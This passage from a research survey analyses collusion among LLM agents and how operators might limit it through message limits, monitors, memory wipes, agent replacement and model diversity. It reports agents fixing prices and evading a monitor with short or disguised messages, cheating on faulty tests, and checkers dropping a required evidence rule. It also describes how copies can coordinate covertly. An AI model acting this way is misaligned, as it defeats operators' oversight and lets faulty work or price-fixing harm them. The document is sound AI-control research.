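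Weak models may struggle to follow a required format. Orogat and colleagues required models to write a plan in a fixed format before answering questions. A small model, Qwen-7B, broke the format on 84.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 13.0% to 3.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 never broke it. The experiment tested plans, not messages between agents, but a message that the software can't read would presumably fail in the same way.

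For a team of strong models, the larger drawback is that a form covers only what its designer foresaw. If the checker's form has no field for "the writer asked me to skip this file", an honest checker can't use the form to report that request. A free-text field that goes only to a person would solve this without giving the agents a new way to talk to each other.

Length limits don't have this problem, but they make agents choose what to leave out. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) restricted the length or frequency of messages in four group tasks, using four models. They conclude that agents didn't reliably keep the messages that mattered most, and that cooperation generally fell. In one task, agents could invest their money privately or in a shared fund that earned more for the group. With ordinary prompts, Llama-4 agents made 61.2% of their investments in the shared fund before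 the limit and none after it.

Their other results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Two of the other three models made no shared investments even without the limit, so it could not reduce their cooperation. When the prompts included advice from theories of teamwork, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's rate fell from 83.1% to 6.7%, but Qwen3.6's rose from 56.8% to 83.1%. In another task, where agents had to pool their clues to find the best candidate, the limit reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% for GPT-5.5 agents with the teamwork advice but raised it from 66.7% to 100% for Qwen3.6 agents with ordinary prompts. These scores move in steps of a third, so they seem to rest on very few votes. An operator who wanted to use a length limit would have to test it on the actual team.

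### Is there a rate below which agents can't coordinate?

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, proves that under certain assumptions, coordination between agents of unequal ability fails when the channel between them is narrower than some threshold. Ability in this model means memory. An agent with less memory can't tell apart some situations that an agent with more memory can.

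Suppose the writer distinguishes six situations and a weaker checker distinguishes only two, each of which covers three of the writer's. If the writer can send one bit per step, it has two possible messages for three situations. Two of the situations must share a message, and the checker can't respond to them differently even if the writer wants it to. Separating all three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The general formula is

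R_crit = log₂ |Q_A| − log₂ |Q_B|,

where |Q_A| and |Q_B| are the numbers of situations that the abler and the weaker agent can distinguish. Below this critical rate, the mismatch between the two agents' intentions stays above some fixed positive amount, whatever code they use. Nixon measures the mismatch by adding up the differences in their beliefs, their choice of actions and the reward they expect. In one small simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states could distinguish 781 classes of history and an agent with one state could distinguish 289, which gives a critical rate of about 1.43 bits per step.

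The proof assumes that both agents work from the same history and that the weaker agent's categories are made by merging the abler agent's. At least one merged category must have positive probability and contain more situations than there are messages. The formula also treats all situations as equally common. When some are much more common than others, the agents can need fewer bits on average. Nixon's more exact benchmark for the same environment was 0.29 bits per step when the agents acted at random and 0.08 when they followed near-optimal policies. However, reaching the critical rate doesn't guarantee success. In a test with a strict tolerance for mismatch, the lowest whole-number rate that worked was 10 bits per step, although the formula gave 1.43.

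An operator can't yet use this result to choose a limit because, as Nixon acknowledges, nobody knows how to count the categories of a real LLM. The critical rate is zero for agents of equal ability, so the theorem offers no protection against a team of copies of the same model. Communicating below the critical rate means only that some of the intent gets lost. A writer and a checker that need to agree on only one thing, such as whether to pass today's change, may need far less communication than the theorem requires for full agreement.

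The threshold also applies to honest cooperation. Nixon extends the reasoning to people who supervise a more capable AI system by comparing pairs of its answers, since each comparison conveys at most one bit of information. An operator who restricts every channel equally may therefore weaken oversight as well as collusion.

### Open channels with a monitor

Monitoring a channel doesn't change how well agents can coordinate. The operator hopes that agents will behave better if they know someone is reading their messages, or that the monitor will catch them if they misbehave. *Colosseum*, for example, has agents post their messages on a shared blackboard where researchers can read them. Monitoring only slightly reduces the useful work agents can do, but it requires someone to read the messages.

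Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested both open messages and monitoring in a simulated metals market with five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers. Each lot of metal cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to buyers, so the competitive price was $90. In each of 30 rounds, buyers named the price they would pay (the bid) and sellers the price they would accept (the ask). The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In the basic version, each seller could also send one message per round to all the others. The researchers ran ten sessions with these messages and ten without.

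They then added two kinds of pressure. In the oversight condition, the sellers read a warning that a new system was monitoring their messages and that colluders would lose their licences. An overseer agent scored the messages each round, and if it ever gave the top score for collusion, the sellers could send at most five characters per message from then on. In the urgency condition, a note from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins.

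| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $612.82 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $450.60 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $364.69 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $377.81 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $449.89 |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their prices grew more alike over time. Another model, which read the sellers' private reasoning but not their messages, also found more attempts to coordinate when messages were allowed. The evidence from trade prices is weaker, because the 95% intervals with messages ($88.06 to $92.87) and without them ($86.18 to $89.69) overlap. Sellers without messages still showed some inclination to cooperate, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked for more than the competitive price.

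The sellers that talked to each other also earned less on average, though the profit estimates are very uncertain. Dividing profit by the margin on each lot suggests that these sellers made about 43 trades per session, compared with about 79 for the silent sellers. They seem to have held out for high prices and lost sales, so an operator who looked only at profits could miss the attempt to collude. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of successful collusion requires every colluder to gain, so these average results would not meet it.

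Oversight lowered the average price to $86.24, and its interval of $85.15 to $87.30 is entirely below the one for unmonitored messages. But the oversight combined a warning, a monitor, a threat and a five-character limit on messages, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. Five characters are also enough to convey an exact price. There are 2,001 whole-cent prices from $80 to $100, so naming one takes about 11 bits, and five characters from the full Unicode set can carry several times that. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate in very short messages. Another planned to sound out its rivals "without signaling collusion or price fixing", which suggests that monitoring may change how agents write without changing what they are trying to do. Schroeder de Witt argues that sufficiently capable agents can create channels that monitors miss.

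When the chief executive's threat was present, oversight made almost no difference to the price. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the sellers may have been unwilling to lower their prices, with or without collusion. If each seller has its own strong reason to charge $96, restricting what the sellers say to each other won't bring the price down.

Monitoring can also fail when it catches bad conduct but leaves it visible to other agents. In Vaid's experiments with smaller teams, the agents shared a record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) still cheated. An audit note saying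 that an acceptance had been reversed cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and others may behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Warnings in the team chat reduced cheating, the opposite of the shared record's effect. When an honest agent used the chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when nobody wrote anything. A message from the cheater in favour of the cheat made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating. In the networks of 256 agents, 12% were cheating after three rounds when honest agents sent warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. An operator who had closed the chat to prevent collusion, but kept the record so that agents could build on one another's work, would have removed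 the warnings without stopping the cheating.

Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that a system warn the team before it accepts any work, and accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. In the code team, this is a reason to let the checker write to everyone about a suspected fault, even if the operator closes most other links. Deleting rejected work from the record might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future experiments.

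## Restricting memory, repeated contact and membership

Agents that can't exchange messages may still collude if they work together repeatedly and remember how the others behaved. An operator can try to prevent this by shortening the agents' memory, splitting up partners or changing the group's members.

### Patience and delay

The earlier game between two agents that check each other's code was a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat, but each can gain by cheating. Cooperating in that game meant being lax, which was bad for the operator. Suppose each player still earns 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, but a player who cheats on a cooperator now earns 5 instead of 4.

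If each player again answers cheating by cheating for good, cooperation depends as before on δ, the weight on the next round, which economists call the *discount factor*. It holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

If the operator hides the agents' actions so that a player discovers cheating only after k rounds, the cheater earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 afterwards, for a total of (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Cooperation then holds only if δ^k ≥ 1/2. With k = 5, δ must be at least about 0.87. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same condition for two firms that can change their prices only every so often. It also mentions that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. Buying in bulk made it more tempting to undercut rivals in each auction, and rivals had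 to wait longer to retaliate.

Lengthening the delay doesn't stop collusion until the delay reaches a threshold. Agents with δ = 0.95 can keep colluding through a delay of 13 rounds, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51, but not through a delay of 14, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. Cao and Hu's model of pricing advice has the same kind of threshold. No fixed delay stops agents that are patient enough, and nobody knows the right δ for an LLM. Combining limits works better. If the operator also rotates partners, with a 10% chance of a change after every round, δ effectively falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and a delay of five rounds is enough to stop collusion.

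Larger groups also need more patience to collude. In Ivaldi and colleagues' basic model, n sellers share the profit from a high price, and any one of them can take all of it for a round by undercutting the rest. Collusion requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. The threshold also rises when outsiders can enter the market. If a competitor enters for one round with probability μ and always charges the competitive price, two sellers need δ ≥ 1/(2 − μ).

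Noise can be more effective than delay. In another version of the model, sellers see only their own sales, and with probability μ nobody buys that round. A seller with no sales can't tell whether its partner cheated, so it has to start a price war either way. Even if price wars never end, collusion requires δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − μ)), which no amount of patience can satisfy once μ exceeds 1/2. But agents with a long memory don't have to react to a single bad round. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. They see one another's actions but not the probabilities behind them. Each player keeps testing the record statistically and punishes the others once the evidence of cheating is strong enough. The paper proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way.

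Hiding information can also make collusion easier. Members of a European graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly typed its own sales, so that they learned only the total. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why a cartel might want this. More information helps members catch cheats and adapt their agreement to the market, but it also shows each member when cheating would be most profitable. When each firm keeps to its home market and would notice an intruder anyway, this last effect can outweigh the other two. Members who see less can then sustain the cartel even if they care less about future profits. On the code team, hiding which changes carry a large bonus for finding faults would also hide when an agent would gain most by betraying a colluding partner.

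### Repeated contact between LLM agents

LLM agents follow this theory only roughly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games of this kind and scored the results from 0 (everyone cheats) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The average was 0.07 when agents met once and 0.59 when they kept the same partner. When partners changed every round, it fell to 0.32, even though the agents could read how each new partner had behaved before. It fell to 0.23 when they could also read about their partners' earlier partners. Splitting up pairs therefore reduced cooperation considerably but did not eliminate it.

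Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round from 70% to 90% in a prisoner's dilemma, and found that this made no difference to agents with a fixed partner. This is consistent with the theory, since the threshold for sustaining cooperation with their payoffs is 50%. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) compared a wider range of discount factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99), and most models cooperated more as the factor rose. But in the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's model always cooperated even when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, while Google's Gemini always cheated, as the theory predicts. An operator who shortens contact between agents therefore can't assume that they will respond as a rational player would.

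Memory has an even less regular effect. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in four games for up to 500 rounds and let the agents see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Agents with no memory mostly cheated. Two rounds of memory raised cooperation sharply in most models, but longer memories reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80.

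Liu and colleagues think that a long record keeps old cheating in view and makes it harder for the agents to recover trust. Cooperation largely returned when they kept the prompt the same length but filled it with an invented history of cooperation, so the content of the memory mattered, not only its length. An operator who cut such agents' memory from 80 rounds to two could increase collusion.

### How checkers learn to stop checking

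Agents that review each other's work are mainly tempted to break the operator's rule, rather than to betray each other as players in these games are. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduced a test of this, which *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses and describes in detail.

Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as checking a program for bugs or searching a database, and software logs every tool call it makes. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages of at most 200 characters each, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. Logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so they never fit in the messages, and an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

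Agents can expect to earn more points by breaking the rule. An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging its partner's work, and another 10 if the partner correctly judges the agent's work. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the partner's work was correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it without the log earned an expected 8.7 points for that verdict, while rejecting it earned 1.3. After each episode, the agents find out whether their verdicts were right and write themselves a private note, so an agent that follows the rule learns about 87% of the time that its verdict was wrong.

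Shi, Zhang and Yang tested ten models and found that in 93.6% of runs, both agents eventually accepted each other's work without the logs, though never in the first episode. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the rates on a fifth of the task sequences, the rates ranged from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Better models were not safer; Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes. A more competent partner is right more often, so an agent gains more by accepting its work without evidence. The change also shows in the agents' notes. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted work without a log.

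This kind of collusion doesn't depend on retaliation. Accepting earns more than rejecting even in a single episode, whatever the partner does, so the threshold of δ ≥ 1/2 is irrelevant. Repetition matters because it gives the agents feedback, and they need memory to retain what they learn from it. Breaking up the pair would therefore probably change each agent's behaviour little, while clearing their memories would probably change it a lot.

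### Trying to end collusion

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies and several others on pairs that were already colluding. The experiment used only the code tasks and two rounds of messages. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite or the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Once both agents had accepted without the logs in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's history, collecting 15 histories per model, or 45 in all. Cahyono then restarted each history under different conditions, usually for five more episodes, making 1,325 runs in total. Because every condition began from the same histories, differences in how the collusion had formed could not explain the results.

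The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the logs.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty for accepting without the log | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with an explanation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
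| One fresh agent, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fresh agent, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Two fresh agents, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| No past chat, reward stops | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| No private notes, reward stops | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| No reasons for past verdicts, reward stops | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| No memory at all, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. But stopping the rewards did not end it, even when every episode opened with a notice that they were no longer available. The notice seemed to affect GPT-6-Luna, but its collusion rate fell in only 8 of 15 histories. How the pair had started, by explicit agreement or by drifting into accepting, made no difference.

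The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log. If partners were right 87% of the time, as in Luo and colleagues' runs, this would have made rejecting better by 2.6 points. The agents had only four episodes to notice this, and none of the three models reliably changed its behavior without an explanation. A message that named the violation reduced collusion in all 15 of GPT-6-Luna's histories but had much less effect on the other two models.

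Cahyono also cut the histories before collusion had begun, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough. In 88 of 90 cases the agents accepted straight away. Since they stopped rejecting as soon as the rule allowed it, repetition alone does not explain why they kept accepting after the reward for doing so had gone.

### Replacing a colluder

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and keeping its name. With the reward stopped, the fresh agent never accepted without the log, so the pair no longer colluded. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. GPT-6-Luna's rate was also 73% when it was told about the replacement. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted without the log less often with the fresh partner than with the old one, so a partner that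 follows the rule seems to have some influence.

When the reward was running, the newcomer also learned to accept. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, it formed again in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for fresh pairs. Fresh DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, so a remaining colluder could not raise the rate.

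Bringing in a newcomer from a different model did not reliably prevent collusion either. Across the six mixed pairings, collusion formed again in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh. The newcomer's readiness to accept collusion mattered a good deal. DeepSeek newcomers joined in quickly, while pairings of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluded again in only 13 of 30 runs. The newcomers faced the same rewards as the agents they replaced and mostly learned to collude too, unlike the entrants in Ivaldi and colleagues' model, which weaken collusion because they always compete.

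A newcomer that resists those rewards can help. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to base its verdicts on whether the log had arrived. Paired with an untrained agent, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. The untrained partner's rate changed little, at 69%. If the code team's operator can't fix the rewards, replacing a checker with another that learns from the same feedback probably delays the problem by only a few episodes.

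### Wiping part of the memory

Clearing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history once the reward had stopped. When Cahyono deleted only one of the past chat, the private notes or the reasons given for earlier verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion. The exception was GPT-6-Luna without its chat.

The models also differed in which parts of the record sustained their collusion. GPT-6-Luna relied on the chat and the reasons, Gemini relied partly on the chat, and DeepSeek colluded in nearly every episode whichever part was missing. Deleting the private notes did little to reduce collusion in any of them, although those notes are where Luo and colleagues saw agents loosening the rule. Without the chat, Gemini's collusion rate fell to 22% in pairs that had drifted into accepting but stayed at 96% in pairs that had made an explicit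 agreement, perhaps because the agents had restated the agreement elsewhere. An operator who deletes the part of a record that looks incriminating may leave enough for the agents to reconstruct it.

In a small pilot with five of GPT-6-Luna's histories, deleting memories by age worked better than deleting them by type. With a full memory, the pairs colluded in 72% of episodes after the reward stopped. When they could remember only the last five episodes, the rate was 24% over the first five episodes and zero over the next five, by which time the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. With only two episodes of memory, collusion stopped at once. In many of Liu and colleagues' games, by contrast, a shorter memory helped agents cooperate because it helped them forgive each other. The agents in the pilot had nothing to forgive, and a shorter memory mainly removed the evidence that accepting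 had once been rewarded.

Even a full memory wipe can fail if the agents can look up what they have forgotten. Cahyono ran another pilot in Agrawal and colleagues' metals market, where sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and matched the last price. Cahyono doesn't count this as evidence about collusion, because nothing in that version of the market pushed prices down again. The code team could still have the same problem, because its repository contains every past change and may contain every past approval. A checker with no memory could read there that the team has always accepted summaries.

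### Widening the channel

Cahyono's most effective remedy was to remove the message limit, which did not require a monitor to catch colluding agents first. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through, and made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

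The message limit and the reward had therefore both helped to cause the collusion. The limit made proper checking impossible, so the agents had to either reject good work or trust each other. An operator who shortens the code team's messages should first make sure that a checker can still get whatever evidence the rules require. Raising the limit slightly might not help. Luo and colleagues found that over six episodes, untrained agents colluded 40.0% of the time with a limit of 100 characters per message, 43.3% with 200 and 51.7% with 400. The complete log didn't fit within any of these limits, so quadrupling the limit didn't reduce collusion.

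A wide enough channel may not be sufficient either. When Luo and colleagues let untrained agents send the whole log, checkers still accepted work without a complete copy in 47.5% of verdicts. Some of these logs had arrived with only their formatting changed, but the figure was still 35% under a less strict check. The difference from Cahyono's result may come from who sent the logs. Cahyono's settings describe the faulty agent's delivery as scripted, so its log presumably always arrived, whereas Luo and colleagues left the agents to send their own. Cahyono's agents also earned points for rejecting faulty work, so they could follow the rule without losing points. For the code team, the safest version of this remedy would be to have the operator's software give the checker the full log directly.

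### Is it really collusion?

Cahyono studied one game, with agents that kept a full transcript. Agents that store summaries might behave differently. The 45 histories also came only from pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped colluding more easily. In a pilot on database tasks with five of GPT-6-Luna's histories, collusion continued when the reward stopped silently but nearly ended after a notice that the reward had stopped (1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the code tasks).

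A more basic objection is that the agents were coping sensibly with a bad rule. They could never satisfy the condition for accepting, most of the work they rejected was good, and their instructions told them to maximise reward as well as to follow the rule. Cahyono largely agrees, calling the behaviour a reasonable adaptation at first, and sees the real problem as its persistence after the reward had stopped. But the agents could still have obeyed the rule by rejecting the work, and not doing so did damage. In Luo and colleagues' runs with the narrow channel, about 13% of the work was wrong and the agents accepted most of it, with these wrong acceptances making up 10.5% of all verdicts.

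It is less clear that the agents were acting together. In 36 of the 45 histories there was no explicit agreement, and each agent may simply have concluded on its own that summaries were good enough. That would explain why the remaining agent carried on even though its partner kept rejecting its work. The agents also showed little loyalty to each other. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked colluding agents whether the log had arrived, and the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was an honest "no". None of the 60 answers was a lie. When a partner admitted its work might be wrong and asked for approval anyway, the agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

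These experiments are therefore better evidence about how agents learn to ignore a rule than about how they conspire. A checker that stops checking is equally useless to the operator whether or not the agents conspired. But if each agent learned separately to ignore the rule, limiting how well they can coordinate would not fix the problem.

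## Using agents that differ from one another

Agents can make the same choice because they are alike, even if they exchange no messages, have never met and don't learn from the same rewards. An operator can try to prevent this by using agents that differ in their underlying model, goals or information. Changing the model alone may not be enough, since in Cahyono's experiments collusion often formed again after an agent running on a different model joined.

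### Matching choices without a message

Suppose two agents each name a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize only if they name the same one. If they choose at random, they match 1% of the time. People do better by choosing focal points such as 1, 50 or 100, but they have to guess how somebody else thinks.

If two copies of one model read the same prompt and the software always takes the model's most likely answer, they will nearly always give the same answer. Operators often allow some randomness, but the copies will still match often. If a model answers 50 in 70% of cases and 42 in the rest, two copies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Neither copy has to guess the other's answer or even know that the other exists, whereas the earlier argument from copies required each agent to reason about the other.

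*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions. Economists had already put these questions to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In the "pick" version, players choose any option. In the "guess" version, they try to name a partner's choice, and in the "coordinate" version, both players score only if they match. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

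The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect matching on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives average scores for people, three large Llama models pooled together, and two large Qwen models pooled together.

| Questions and version | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
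| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People score close to 1 when they pick without trying to match, and much higher when they try. The models score about 2 even when they aren't asked to match, and trying raises their score only a little. Most of their matching therefore seems to come from their similarity, and an operator can't remove it by making the agents less willing to collude.

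Mixing different kinds of players reduces coordination. Models from one family gave matching answers more often than models from several families. When Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in the "coordinate" version, the score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones.

The models' focal points can also be fragile. People trying to match each other's choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. More reasoning didn't help, and gpt-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification before taking the first option. An operator could disrupt coordination based on this habit by showing each agent the options in a different order.

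On the other hand, a shared instruction can create a focal point. When the prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, and scored 4.96 out of 5 in the "pick" version. Two different models may therefore behave more alike when they share a system prompt.

### Isolated copies that read each other's text

The checker on the code team has to read what the writer produces, so it also matters how much two isolated agents can convey through a text. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested this with seven models from four developers. One instance of a model saw two words, was told which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A second instance, which couldn't see the first one's context, read the descriptions and had to name the target. Each of 300 word pairs was used twice, once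 with each word as the target, and counted as a success only if the reader was right both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

When the writer could say anything, the models scored between 69% and 100%. Much of this success was unremarkable, because the writers often openly marked the right answer. Shirnin and Kudelya then told the writers to hide the coordination from an ordinary reader, and counted a trial as a failure if a separate model noticed an explicit marker. Six of the seven models scored between 5% and 64%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92%. Some of the scores were low because writers used up their token limit before finishing.

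Performance was weaker when the writer and reader were models from different families. Scores ranged from 40% to 83% and averaged 62% over six pairings of Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Copies scored 100%, but only because this test used 30 word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. On the full set, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen had scored only 39% and 37% with their copies. The experiment therefore supports the claim that using a different model makes coordination harder, but it can't establish how much harder.

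A capable reader may partly make up for the difference. Gemini correctly interpreted gpt-oss-120B's descriptions 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Qwen. All the readers had been told that they were playing a game and should look for the target. In a few informal attempts with readers that hadn't been told this, Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination. The scores are best read as evidence of how well agents can coordinate when both are trying to, in a task much simpler than hiding a fault from an operator.

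### Number against similarity

Suppose a plan needs all 20 agents in a group to go along with it, and each does so with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the probability that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Now suppose that half the time something makes them act as one, so that either all go along or all refuse, and the rest of the time they decide independently. The probability that all 20 go along becomes

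0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.12 ≈ 0.51.

Doubling the group to 40 agents would reduce the figure from 12% to 1.5% if the agents were independent, but only from 51% to 46% if they acted as a single agent half the time. In the second case, adding more agents could never bring it below 45%. If the operator instead kept 20 agents but got them to act as a single agent only a tenth of the time, the figure would fall to about 20%.

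Agents that differ from one another can still be made to act alike. In *Voluntary Collusion*, changing the wording of the offer made three models from two developers accept a private channel every time.

In this example, the share of the time that agents act as one equals the correlation between any two agents' decisions, which is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Researchers haven't measured this correlation across many models for decisions to collude, but they have for mistakes.

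### How alike are the errors of different models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. Having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Independence is therefore hardest to achieve with the strong models that operators would most like to use.

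Newer studies also found that models share wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared some confident wrong answers to hard science questions, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

Correlation matters less for a pair of checkers than one might expect. If two checkers miss faults with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss the same fault with probability

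p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study how 15 models from five families judged whether claims were true. They used the models' answers and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

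Suppose each of the two checkers on the code team misses 20% of faults. Both miss the same fault 9.8% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% of the time if the correlation is 0.26. With checkers that each miss only 10% of faults, the figure is 4.2% even at a correlation of 0.36. More accurate checkers may well be more alike, as Kim and colleagues found, but their correlation would have to rise to 0.8 before they did as badly as the less accurate pair at 0.26. The operator would usually gain more from choosing more accurate checkers than from choosing different brands. Pairs also vary a great deal. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

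Similarity does more damage in large groups. In the example with 20 agents, correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 would mean that all of them go along 40% and 32% of the time, compared with 12% if they were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth then gives

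k/(1 + (k − 1) × 0.39) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do this on fewer than one. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items on which people disagree.

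Even when two groups have the same average correlation between pairs, one can fail as a whole more often than the other. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all faults, and any two of them miss faults independently, so the correlation between every pair is zero. If the third misses a fault exactly when the first two give the same verdict, all three miss 25% of faults. If it misses a fault exactly when the first two disagree, they never all miss the same fault.

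In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that models all failed together more often than the correlations between pairs predicted. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on those correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that an operator should measure how often a whole team fails together rather than infer this from pairs.

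Diversity can still help despite these results, but how the operator combines verdicts matters. In the Colombian law test, the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Giving every checker a veto uses some of this variety, but it can't catch a fault that every checker misses.

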